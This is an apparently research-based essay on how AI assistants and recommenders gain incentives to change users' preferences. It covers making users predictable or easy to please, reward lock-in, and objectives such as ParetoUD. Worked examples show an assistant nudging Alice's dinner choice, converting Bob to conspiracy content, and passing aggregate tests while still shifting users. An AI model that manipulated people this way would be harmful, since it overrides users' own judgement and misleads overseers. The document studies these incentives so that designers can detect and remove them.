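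Both before and after the talk, she would rather the assistant never gave it, by the same margin of 5. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while giving the talk twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The policy that maximizes real-time reward gives the talk at every step except the last.

The gain depends entirely on comparing one version of the user's numbers with the other's. If 25 means she is five times better off than at 5, the pep talk may be a kindness, but if she has only become a more generous rater, it has annoyed her without benefiting her. Carroll and colleagues favour respecting her judgement, since both versions of her agree on what the assistant should do. That seems right for a product whose scores come from ratings, because a higher rating could come from either a happier user or a more lenient one.

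### Easier to satisfy and easier to predict

In these examples the assistant always knows what the user wants, and it changes her preferences because it can score higher on the new ones. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) attributes this satisfaction motive to recommenders that plan far ahead, which gain by shifting preferences "so they are easier to satisfy". The motive does not come from uncertainty about preferences, so learning them does not remove it.

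An assistant that has to guess what the user wants has a further reason to change her preferences. If they become easier to guess, it will be right more often, even if being right is worth no more than before. This is the prediction motive, and it exists only while the assistant is uncertain about what she will want when it has to act. Knowing her habits may not remove it, because an assistant may be quite sure that Alice wants a salad on half of all evenings and still have no idea whether she wants one tonight.

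The idea goes back to Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which says that the best solution for an algorithm that maximises clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in Goodreads' *Human Compatible Quotes*). A predictable user clicks on more of what the algorithm shows her, and Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the mechanism some support with a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarise users early so that its later recommendations succeeded more consistently.

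Russell's wording concerns algorithms with a fixed objective, clicks, and not the preference-uncertain assistants that the same book proposes as a replacement. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* also treats the two separately. It blames click-maximising algorithms for making people more predictable, and it lists as an open problem how to ensure that the new kind of assistant has no incentive to make preferences "easier to satisfy". Neither passage applies the prediction motive to an assistant that is uncertain about preferences, but the same reasoning extends easily to one. Such an assistant can raise its score by making what the user wants easier to predict, just as a click-maximiser can by making her clicks easier to predict.

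Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test that isolates the prediction motive. A program guesses two random numbers, each of which averages zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty now and removes the other number's variance, σ², from the penalty later, so it lowers the total penalty whenever σ² is more than 0.25. Because the program has nobody to please, it can gain from such a guess only by making the target easier to predict.

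Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusted each guess to reduce the current penalty, regardless of the next round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs a group of learners side by side and replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With large groups, the learners often came to guess above 0.5, even though the penalty was unchanged and each learner was still adjusting to the current round. A designer who relies on short-sighted training to hide the prediction motive can bring it back by changing how the training selects among models.

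People can also become easier to model without any change in what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers reworded the question they asked people so that the answers would fit the mathematical model that learned from them. One rewording led to better-aligned learned reward functions, but another, designed for a different model, did not do so consistently. Getting people to answer in the form a learner expects can therefore improve what it learns, though careful wording doesn't guarantee this. An assistant that chose the wording itself could gain the same benefit.

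### Asking Alice or nudging her

A small example with invented numbers shows how to measure the prediction motive. Alice is equally likely to want a salad or a burger tonight. Serving the meal she wants is worth 1, and serving the other is worth 0. The assistant can ask her, which subtracts 0.10, and her answer is right 90 per cent of the time. It can also nudge her towards one of the meals, which subtracts 0.05. The nudge changes nothing if she already wants that meal, and it changes her mind 80 per cent of the time if she wants the other.

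| What the assistant does | Chance that the meal fits her later preference | Cost | Score by later preferences | Score by original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asks | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Asks, then nudges her towards her answer | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Nudges without asking | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

If the designer scores the assistant by what Alice wants when the food arrives, its best policy is to pick a meal at random and nudge her towards it. Suppose it picks the burger. There is a 50 per cent chance that she already wants it, and if she doesn't, the nudge has an 80 per cent chance of changing her mind. The probability that she wants the burger when it arrives is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

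An assistant that already knew her preference would score 1 by serving it and 0.95 by nudging her first, so it wouldn't nudge her. In this example, the assistant nudges her only because it is uncertain about her preference. The nudge depends just as much on the scoring rule. If meals were scored by her original preferences, a nudge couldn't improve any meal and would only lower the score, so asking would be best.

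The general rule is short. Let e be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong after any questions it has asked, s the nudge's success rate and k its cost. Without a nudge the meal is right with probability 1 − e. A nudge towards the best guess rescues a share s of the errors, so the expected gain is

es − k

and the nudge pays when es is greater than k. Before any question, es is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, far above the cost of 0.05. After the 90 per cent question it is 0.08, which is still enough. With these figures the nudge stops paying only once the chance of error is below 0.05/0.8, or 6.25 per cent.

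A better question can remove the incentive to nudge. If asking carries a penalty of 0.02 and the answer is right 95 per cent of the time, asking alone scores 0.93, asking and then nudging scores 0.92, and nudging alone scores 0.85. The designer must meet two conditions. The error that remains after the question must be below 6.25 per cent, so that the assistant doesn't follow the question with a nudge. The remaining error and the penalty for asking must also add up to less than 0.15, the amount the assistant loses by nudging without asking. That total is 0.20 for the original question and 0.07 for the better one.

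The nudge also makes Alice's answer less valuable. In the off-switch game the assistant had a reason to protect her honest answers, because it used them to judge which action was worth taking. Without the nudge, the 90 per cent question raises the chance of a right meal from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain four times the 0.10 lost by asking. If the assistant is going to nudge her anyway, the question raises that chance only from 0.90 to 0.98. The gain of 0.08 is less than the 0.10 lost, so the assistant stops asking. In general, an available nudge multiplies the value of any reduction in error by 1 − s, so a more persuasive assistant has less need to know about the person it is persuading.

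### How the two motives combine

The satisfaction motive appears when one meal is worth more than the other. Suppose a correct burger is worth 1.2 and a correct salad 1, perhaps because Alice enjoys burgers more when she wants them. The assistant knows she wants a salad and can see whether a nudge has worked before it serves her. Serving the salad is worth 1, while nudging her towards the burger is worth 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.05 = 1.11, so complete knowledge of her preferences no longer removes the incentive to change them.

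If the assistant doesn't know what she wants and can't see the effect of its nudge, nudging her towards the burger scores 1.03 and nudging her towards the salad scores 0.85. When the meals were worth the same, it had no reason to favour either one. Now the prediction motive gives it a reason to nudge her, and the satisfaction motive makes it favour the burger.

The gain from changing a known preference grows with the number of dinners, while the gain from nudging Alice to resolve uncertainty does not. If the meals are again of equal value, her preference lasts for ten dinners, and the assistant learns exactly what she wants from her reaction to the first, then guessing scores 0.5 on the first evening and 1 on each of the others, a total of 9.5. Nudging her at the start raises the total to 9.85. The gain of 0.35 would be the same over a thousand dinners, because the assistant would soon have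 corrected its mistake without the nudge. By contrast, converting an Alice who is known to want salads into one who wants burgers gains an average of 0.16 per dinner, minus a single deduction of 0.05, for a total of 1.55 over ten dinners and almost 160 over a thousand.

Good feedback therefore limits what an assistant can gain from making people predictable, but not what it can gain from making them easy to please. If feedback never arrives, as with advice whose results nobody records, the gain from making people predictable also grows with time, and would total 3.95 over ten dinners.

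### A mistake that comes true

The tests for steering can miss this kind of influence. Suppose asking the 90 per cent question lowers the score by only 0.05. The best policy, judged by Alice's later preferences, is then to ask her and nudge her towards her answer, which scores 0.88. Suppose the designer tests this policy on 1,000 simulated users, half of whom want each meal. After asking, the assistant is wrong about what 100 of them want. It then nudges every user towards the meal it believes they want, and 80 of those 100 come to want the meal it wrongly attributed to them.

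About 40 users have moved in each direction, so half of the group still wants each meal, and the average belief matches what a neutral script would have produced. The assistant is also well calibrated, since it is 98 per cent sure of each user's preference and correct for 980 of them. It has passed both checks even though 8 per cent of the users now want a different meal because it misunderstood them.

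Comparing each user's preference before and after would reveal this. The definition that Carroll and colleagues use would also cover it, because it applies to whole paths of preferences and not just to final preferences. In this example, no user switches under the policy that does nothing, while each kind of switch has a probability of 4 per cent under the policy that asks and nudges.

### The open window

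Returning to an assistance game with a fixed θ may not avoid these problems, and an example from Armstrong shows why. An AI is in a room with a person who values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1. It can suggest keeping the window shut or opening it. It can also suggest a video about mountain climbing, which will make her think of fresh air and value an open window at 4, or looking up the local pollution figures, which will frighten her irrationally and make her value a closed window at 3. The changes to her preferences are small but permanent.

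The AI expects 2 from a plain suggestion to keep the window closed and 4 from the video, so it recommends the video. She opens the window and is pleased with it, although by her original values the open window is worth 1 and the closed one 2. If the AI had sent her to the pollution figures, she would have kept the window closed and been pleased with that. She would endorse either result, so asking her afterwards whether she is satisfied can't reveal that the AI manipulated her.

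An obvious objection is that an AI looking for her true reward function should recognise the video as interference and disregard its effect. Armstrong replies that this depends on the AI's theory of human error. If the AI assumes that people always express their true values, a single fixed reward function can value an open window at 4 after the video and at 1 without it, much as in his heroin example. Under that theory, nothing counts as manipulation. A theory that attributes too much to error is no better, because the AI could conclude that she had wanted the window open all along and was bad at showing it.

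Armstrong would have the AI give priority to people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their wants should form, though he concedes that this proposal isn't well defined yet. Most people would see no difference between the two open windows once they knew what the video was for. He doubts that an AI would work this out just by watching someone make ordinary choices, and asks for examples or proofs that it would. His doubt seems justified, because ordinary choices about windows are weak evidence of what a person thinks of being talked into them.

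Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. A designer can always treat the changeable part of a person as a feature of the world, so that a single reward function covers Alice in every mood. The most natural such function scores each moment according to her mood at the time. This is equivalent to real-time reward, so it brings back the same incentives.

### What the models leave out

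These calculations assume that the assistant knows how people respond to it. Carroll and colleagues take both the user's possible preferences and the rules by which they change as given, and say that a real system would have to learn them. If an assistant believes its nudges work 80 per cent of the time when they actually work 10 per cent of the time, it will nudge Alice without asking and score 0.50 by her later preferences, which is no better than guessing. Asking her would have scored 0.80. An assistant that overrates its own persuasiveness therefore does worse by its own standard as well as by hers.

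They also leave out most of what Alice might think about being nudged. If she minds, her annoyance adds to k, and a small increase is enough to change the best policy. Once k is above 0.10, the best policy is to ask her the original question and do nothing more. But her annoyance has this effect only if the reward function includes it. The reward functions in a DR-MDP score actions and states, and Carroll and colleagues note that these functions have no explicit way to score a change from one set of preferences to another. Alice's objection also counts for little if she holds it only before the nudge, as Bob did.

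In the dinner example, preferences change only if the assistant changes them. But a designer has to estimate how much real preferences would have changed without the assistant. An incentive also doesn't have to affect behaviour. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists, one that training reveals to the learner, and one that the learner pursues.

### Measuring which motive is at work

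A designer can still use the rule to decide what to measure. The assistant's error rate on held-back choices gives e. To estimate s, the designer can ask all users what they want, then show a recommendation to a random half of them. The cost k is harder to measure, but the designer can at least ask users how much they would mind being nudged. If es is well above any plausible k, the objective rewards nudging, and the designer should check for it before release.

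The two motives produce different patterns of persuasion and preference change. An assistant with the prediction motive gains most from persuading users it is unsure about, so it should persuade less as it gets to know them, and their preferences should move towards its early guesses. With the satisfaction motive, the assistant keeps persuading people after it has learned what they want, and their preferences move towards whatever is easiest to supply or earns the highest ratings. If the assistant asks fewer questions just after an upgrade that makes it more persuasive, that is a warning sign of either motive.

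In simulation, the designer can directly test whether uncertainty motivates the assistant to change users by giving a copy of the assistant each user's true preferences at every step and retraining it. If the copy stops trying to change people, uncertainty was the motive, and less burdensome or more accurate questions should help. If it continues, better questions won't solve the problem, because the copy is changing people whose preferences it already knows.

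## Choosing which of a user's changing preferences to serve

An assistant that can see Alice's preferences at every step may still gain by changing them, so its designer has to decide which of her preferences count. Learning more about her will not settle this. Suppose the assistant knows for certain that in January Alice wants it to refuse every later request for fast food, and that in July she wants a burger and thinks the January request was a mistake. The designer still has to choose which of the two preferences the assistant should follow.

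Data can settle some related questions, such as whether July Alice believes something false about salt, or is tired and about to regret the order. In either case, she may still want what she wanted in January. If the assistant rules out both explanations, it must still choose which preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues find no objective that behaves well in all their examples, even when every possible θ is already known. They conclude that the difficulty comes from preference change itself, not from uncertainty about preferences.

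### When no policy suits every version of a person

Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total when that same θ scores every step. A decision process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the user could reach. In symbols, there is no π such that

π ∈ argmax_π′ E_π′[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] for all θ ∈ Θ

Whether a case is ambiguous depends on which policy each version of the user ranks first. Bob's case is ambiguous because the original Bob never wants to see conspiracy content and the converted Bob always does. The daily pep talk makes the user's scores much higher, but both versions of her would rather the assistant did nothing, so that case is unambiguous.

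A designer can always remove the mathematical ambiguity by choosing one rule for scoring whole histories. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such rule turns the problem into an ordinary decision process with a single fixed reward function, as long as the state records the full history. But the proof applies to every such rule, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a true reward function exists behind Alice's changing ones. Even if one does, it would be hard to find. A learning method could try to correct for every bias in what Alice says, but this would take a far better model of human error than researchers have. Alice could instead answer in an ideal state of mind, fully informed and impartial, but no real person can reach that state.

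The scores may also leave out facts that matter. Bob and Diana, the fitness-app user, have identical numbers, so a rule based only on those numbers must either convert Bob or leave Diana inactive. A fuller description would distinguish the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could collect every relevant fact in the form of rewards.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

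They compare eight objectives, most of which resemble something that researchers already use or have proposed:

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Reason for choosing it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | The assistant can gain by changing the user so that later scores rise |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The assistant can shape the judge, and earlier objections count for nothing |
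| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Changing the user does not change the standard | It can lock in old preferences or move the user away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would probably have had by then without the assistant | People change anyway, so the standard should too | It gives no credit for improving on the natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that step, but the assistant must leave the natural course of preferences unchanged | Real-time scoring looks safer once influence is off the table | It rules out helpful influence and may leave the assistant little to do |
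| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | An assistant that ignores the future has no reason to plan a change | Some influence pays at once, and the assistant is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer has picked as correct | Some preferences seem wiser than others | The designer has to pick, and the assistant may still move the user away from that set |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | Every version of the user separately, and none may do worse than if the assistant did nothing | No version should have reason to wish the assistant away | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

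Bob shows how some of these fail. Another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows how others do. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. The best policies are as follows, and where several tie, Carroll and colleagues list the one that seems worst:

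| Objective | Bob, before any conspiracy content | Derek, before he takes up poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Convert him | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
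| Privileged | Depends on which Bob the designer picks | Depends on which Derek the designer picks |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Under final reward, the assistant can influence the preferences it is judged by. As a poet, Derek would rate his days of writing badly. But if the assistant stops encouraging him at the last step, he goes back to dreaming of poetry and approves of all the writing he did. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

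With a privileged reward, the assistant leaves both men alone only if the designer picks Bob's earlier preferences and Derek's later ones. So anyone who thinks it should leave both men alone must reject both "trust the earlier self" and "trust the later self" as general rules. Someone who thinks good poems are worth some misery will disagree about Derek, and Carroll and colleagues accept that readers may object to their verdicts.

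### Initial reward, lock-in and the reluctant poet

Optimizing for initial reward removed the reason to nudge Alice in the dinner example. But serving a user's original preferences can mean preventing any others from forming, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant first learns what he wants. Its best policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy content and, if he loses interest, to draw him back in, whatever he now says. Retraining the assistant every month might not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

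An assistant can also lock in a user's preferences by blocking actions that would change them. In a version of the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*, a dish needs three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The human player also gets θ points for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0, so doing either job makes her like it more. Suppose she starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from ever delivering an onion, even when delivering one would help the team, because it would raise θ to 0.5 and she might then deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates instead, until she learns to like onions, because a dish is worth up to 28 points to a player who loves onions and 26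 to one who loves plates.

Derek's case shows the opposite failure, in which the assistant serves his initial preferences in a way that makes him lose them. Carroll and colleagues give each step of his life as a poet a score of −10 by his later preferences. Suppose that his initial, ambitious preferences score each step of poetry at +10, and that both sets of preferences score a step without it at 0. Over 30 steps, pushing him into poetry scores 300 by his initial preferences. By the preferences he has at each step, it totals 10 − 29 × 10 = −280. The assistant would still push him if his later score were −1,000 a step, because it counts only his initial preferences.

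The assistant gains when Derek writes, and writing makes him miserable, but it gains nothing from the resulting change in his preferences. In the case of the nudge at dinner, the gain came from the change of preference itself. Removing the gain from changing preferences therefore does not remove all influence on them.

In a similar example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. His score then rises from −1 to 0 by his original preferences, but it is −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still misses his target. Real-time reward does better here, as it does with Derek, because it scores the life the assistant has arranged for him by the preferences he has while living it.

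### Unambiguous desirability

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between versions of a person. Let EU_θ(π) be the total that policy π is expected to earn when θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ ∈ Θ

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the user and at least as good for all the rest. The method never has to compare one version's numbers with another's, so a version that hands out large scores gains no extra power.

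It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets the condition. Each time he is shown conspiracy content, the original Bob's score drops from 10 to −100, so showing it even once in a thousand steps violates the condition. The condition also prevents Diana's app from nudging her. *Constructive Alignment* objects that doing nothing passes by construction, and that ParetoUD would probably recommend it in many real cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that their objective is conservative. They suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, its developers should ask whether to build it.

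The condition is strict because Θ includes every version of the user that some policy could produce, even if the assistant would never follow that policy. If an assistant could turn Alice into someone who despises vegetables, that version of her would object to a salad tonight, and her objection is enough to rule it out. A more persuasive assistant can produce more versions of its user, so it has to satisfy more of them and may be able to do less.

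ParetoUD is not always too cautious. In the water example, it permits the assistant to frighten the man, a result the paper marks as hard to assess. This is probably because each version of him uses the same level of anxiety to score one unit of water and two, so anxiety doesn't affect the comparison and every version prefers two. The original man might well object to becoming anxious, but his reward function can't express that objection.

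### What uncertainty adds

Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows θ, so the effects of uncertainty described here are inferences from their definitions, not results they proved.

Under real-time reward, uncertainty adds the prediction motive, as in the dinner example. Final reward strengthens the incentive to nudge, because a nudge can also raise the scores of past mistakes. Suppose the assistant has served ten salads without learning whether Alice wanted them, and she will score all ten at the end. If there is an even chance that she wanted them, the expected total is 5. As before, a nudge subtracts 0.05 from the reward and works 80 per cent of the time, so a single nudge towards salads on the last day raises the expected total to 8.95. Under real-time reward, that nudge would come too late to affect the meals she had already scored.

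Initial reward gives the assistant no reason to change Alice's preferences to match its guess, but uncertainty can give it a reason to keep them from changing. If she has a 30 per cent chance of changing sides within a year, and her answer at the end of the year reports her current preference with 90 per cent accuracy, that answer matches her original preference 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of the time. If the assistant prevents her from changing, the match rises to 90 per cent. Asking her carefully at the start removes most of the incentive to prevent the change.

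With natural shifts reward, the assistant has to estimate what Alice would have wanted without it. The assistant can't change the answer, but once it has begun to affect her, it can't observe the answer either, so it may have to rely on data from similar people who don't use the assistant. This problem is worse for constrained real-time reward. If the designer forbids any action that might alter the natural course of her preferences, uncertainty about which actions alter it will rule out most of them, possibly including asking her questions. If the designer enforces the constraint using the assistant's own model of Alice, errors in the model will allow some actions that influence her.

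A myopic assistant has little reason to reduce its uncertainty, since a question asked today may not help until tomorrow. If the question and the meal fall in separate steps, it never asks and keeps guessing. Under ParetoUD, every version of Alice that the assistant can't rule out has a veto, so the assistant does less when it is more uncertain. It can remove a veto only by learning that the version was never possible, not by steering her away from it, because Θ includes every version that any policy could produce.

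Privileged reward is closest to the original assistance game, because the assistant is uncertain about one fixed standard. The earlier results on deference and steering therefore still apply under the same conditions. But if the standard is what Alice would want with perfect information, her actual requests are weak evidence of it, and the assistant could confidently overrule her in both January and July.

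A designer might instead make the assistant uncertain about which version of the user has authority. As in Armstrong's point about mixtures, its probabilities would then act as weights in a single goal. If the assistant assigns a probability w to the original Bob being the one who counts, it leaves him alone only when

10w − 100(1 − w) > −100w + 100(1 − w)

which requires w to be above about 0.65. Nothing Bob does can provide evidence for the right value of w, because both versions of him behave exactly as the assistant expects. The probability is a moral weight in disguise, and the designer has to set it.

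Leaving open which Bob to serve and minimising the larger of their regrets doesn't avoid this. Each Bob's regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one by his own scores. If the system shows conspiracy content a fraction f of the time, the original Bob's regret is 110f per step and the converted Bob's is 200(1 − f). The larger of the two is smallest when f is about 0.65, so the system would show him conspiracy content on nearly two-thirds of steps. Dividing the converted Bob's scores by ten leaves his wishes unchanged but lowers f to 0.15. Carroll and colleagues expected this method, called minimax regret, to run into trouble because it has to compare regrets across different versions of a person.

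### Philosophers on changing selves

The same problem arises when people choose for themselves. According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit rejected the idea that someone could judge a whole life from outside time, because every evaluation comes from a particular moment in it. Under his "present-aim theory", people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones, so the ambitious Derek should take up poetry. Carroll and colleagues consider this theory broadly equivalent to initial reward.

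L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Becoming a parent, for example, may change what someone cares about so much that neither their earlier nor their later values provide a neutral basis for the choice. Richard Pettigrew replies in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person can decide rationally by taking a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Paul was not convinced. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's proposal is a significant step, but they ask where the weights come from and warn that someone who resets them at every decision may make plans and then abandon them. They also doubt that weights and utilities can be cleanly separated, since the original Bob's −100 may already include his opinion of the man he would become.

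Paul and Pettigrew also disagree about nudges, which matter more for an assistant. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Pettigrew points out that a nudge can produce that judgement, so he requires the person's approval both before and after. Bob's conversion would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long series of actions. His test is safer for a designer, because the assistant controls much of what happens between the two judgements.

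Other philosophers object to making preferences the target at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A standard for a dietary assistant might forbid undisclosed persuasion and require the assistant to honour a user's commitment until the user cancels it in an agreed way. The assistant could then act properly without deciding which Alice is the real one. But somebody still has to write the standard and define what counts as a proper cancellation.

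### Legitimate change and preferences about preferences

Whether Alice's change of mind is acceptable may depend on how it came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Among the eight objectives, those that avoid one of these faults often have the other. For example, a system optimizing real-time reward can convert Bob, and one optimizing initial reward can stop Charlie from outgrowing his habits.

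Nora Ammann, who has developed this distinction, judges whether a preference change is legitimate by how it happened, not by the values that result. For example, one person may come to love jazz by going to concerts because he suspects he is missing something, while another may come to love it in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. Ammann distinguishes these cases by how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The case of a recommender that fills someone's feed with jazz videos falls in between.

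In the formal model, an assistant that persuades Alice with her own blood tests may count as influencing her as much as one that wears her down with daily reminders. A designer can distinguish the two by adding Ammann's test, which means recording whether Alice started the process, knew about it and could stop it. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point rather than a full account, and it doesn't clearly settle mixed cases such as the recommender.

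A related approach is to ask people how they want their preferences to change. These are the meta-preferences that Armstrong wanted an AI to put first, and Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and co-authors, including Armstrong, took up the idea in 2022. Meta-preferences often differ from first-order wants. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. An assistant that helps the smoker quit changes a preference in a direction the smoker has chosen. To represent this, a reward function would also have to score the change from θ to θ′, an extension that Carroll and colleagues suggest.

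Alice's January request was already a meta-preference, because it told the assistant how to treat her later wants. But meta-preferences can change too. If July Alice only wants a burger, the assistant can reasonably remind her of what she asked for. If she no longer wants anyone to hold her to that request, January Alice and July Alice disagree about the meta-preference itself. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George answers that we can still judge welfare as long as the meta-preference does not change along with the preference it is about. That condition holds for the smoker who still wants to quit, but it may not hold for Bob, whose new beliefs could include contempt for anyone who would shield him from them.

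Some people ask others to hold them to a rule, and an assistant could do this more reliably than a friend. But Carroll and colleagues note that an assistant can commit to a plan only if the user can't switch it off, which conflicts with the deference that the off-switch game was meant to secure. A compromise is to let Alice decide in January how she may cancel her request. For instance, she could require herself to confirm any cancellation a day later, which would let her cancel after a lasting change of mind but not because of a passing craving.

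### Limits on change as part of the objective

*Constructive Alignment* turns meta-preferences into limits on what an assistant may do. It divides preferences into layers, from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and values. The assistant estimates how well a person's life goes over a whole trajectory and tries to improve it, but only through policies that respect five constraints.

"Inner coherence" limits how much the assistant sets the layers against each other, for example by indulging Alice's craving at the expense of her wish to be healthy. "Reflective endorsement" limits how much she would reject the whole trajectory, judging by her final preferences. "Bounded influence" caps both the total change in her preferences and the change in any one step, compared with a baseline. "Epistemic integrity" forbids the assistant from making the factual beliefs that shape her preferences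 less accurate on average. "Empowerment under uncertainty" calls for the assistant to keep more of her options open when it is less sure of her preferences.

The last of these constraints is the most relevant to an assistant that is uncertain about a user's preferences. It would make uncertainty a reason to hold back, whereas in the dinner example uncertainty gave the assistant a reason to nudge the user. But it has no formula yet, and it weakens as the assistant becomes more confident, so it offers the least protection when the assistant is confident and wrong.

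The cases of Bob and Alice show gaps in two other constraints, reflective endorsement and bounded influence. Once converted, Bob endorses his conversion, so reflective endorsement doesn't protect him and only the limits on influence and false belief can. The formula for bounded influence compares users' average preferences under the assistant with those under the baseline. In the earlier test on 1,000 simulated users, equal numbers switched in each direction, so the formula would show no influence unless the designer applied it to each user separately.

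The proposal leaves open the distance measures, the limits and the baseline, since choosing them is described as needing both evidence and moral judgement. One limitation acknowledged in the proposal is that comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing course is harmful, as with addiction. Its strength is that designers have to state a limit for each kind of influence, which others can then dispute. Systems whose influence is brief and slight may need fewer of these measures and limits, according to the proposal.

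### Acceptable help without a theory of optimal help

People mostly do an acceptable job of helping friends, pupils and patients whose preferences change, even though nobody has a theory of what the best help would be. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason for cautious optimism about AI assistants. They compare the situation to voting, which societies use even though theorems show that no method of combining preferences has every desirable property.

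This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that designers must solve the philosophy first. A good dietitian who had heard Alice in January would probably remind her in July of what she had said, ask what had changed, and then let her eat the burger. But an assistant may work under different conditions from a human helper. A friend usually has modest powers of persuasion and other things to do, and doesn't search through thousands of strategies for the one that scores highest. An imperfect rule of thumb is therefore fairly safe when a friend follows it, but an optimiser can find the cases where the rule goes wrong, as with Derek, and act on them for every user.

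The reply therefore supports building assistants that avoid clearly bad influence more than it supports giving a powerful optimiser one of the eight objectives. A designer of Alice's assistant could let her current requests decide ordinary meals, ask her in advance how to treat any commitment she makes, and require her agreement before and after any attempt to change her habits. Before release, the designer can test the assistant on simulated versions of Bob, Derek, Diana and Charlie. An assistant that doesn't try to change any of the four avoids converting Bob but also fails to help Diana and Charlie.

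## Removing the incentive by changing the objective

If an assistant converts the simulated Bob during testing, its designer can look for the part of the objective that rewards the conversion and remove it. There are several ways to do this, and the dinner example is a useful first test of each, because a repair has to make asking alone the best policy there. When Alice's later preferences set the score, asking alone earns 0.80, asking and then nudging earns 0.83, and nudging her without asking earns 0.85.

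### Drawing the assistant's incentives

A designer can often spot the problem before training by drawing a causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to analyse objectives. The diagram has a decision node for what the assistant chooses, a utility node for what its objective rewards, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into the decision node means that the assistant can see whatever the arrow comes from when it chooses.

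For Alice's dinner, the decision is which nudge to give and which meal to serve. The diagram contains these paths:

- decision → score, because the meal and the cost of the nudge both count
- decision → later preference → score, because a nudge can change what she wants when the food arrives
- original preference → later preference → score, because she usually goes on wanting what she wanted before

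The second path creates the trouble. Everitt and colleagues say that an assistant has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

Here U is the total score and pa is what the assistant can see. U_{X_d} is the score the assistant would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the assistant's decision otherwise had its usual effects. In the dinner example, one best policy is to nudge Alice towards a burger and serve it, which scores 0.85. If the burger and the penalty for the nudge stayed the same, but Alice had the preference she would have had without the nudge, the chance that the meal suits her would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and the score would fall to 0.45. The 0.40 difference comes entirely from the change in her preference.

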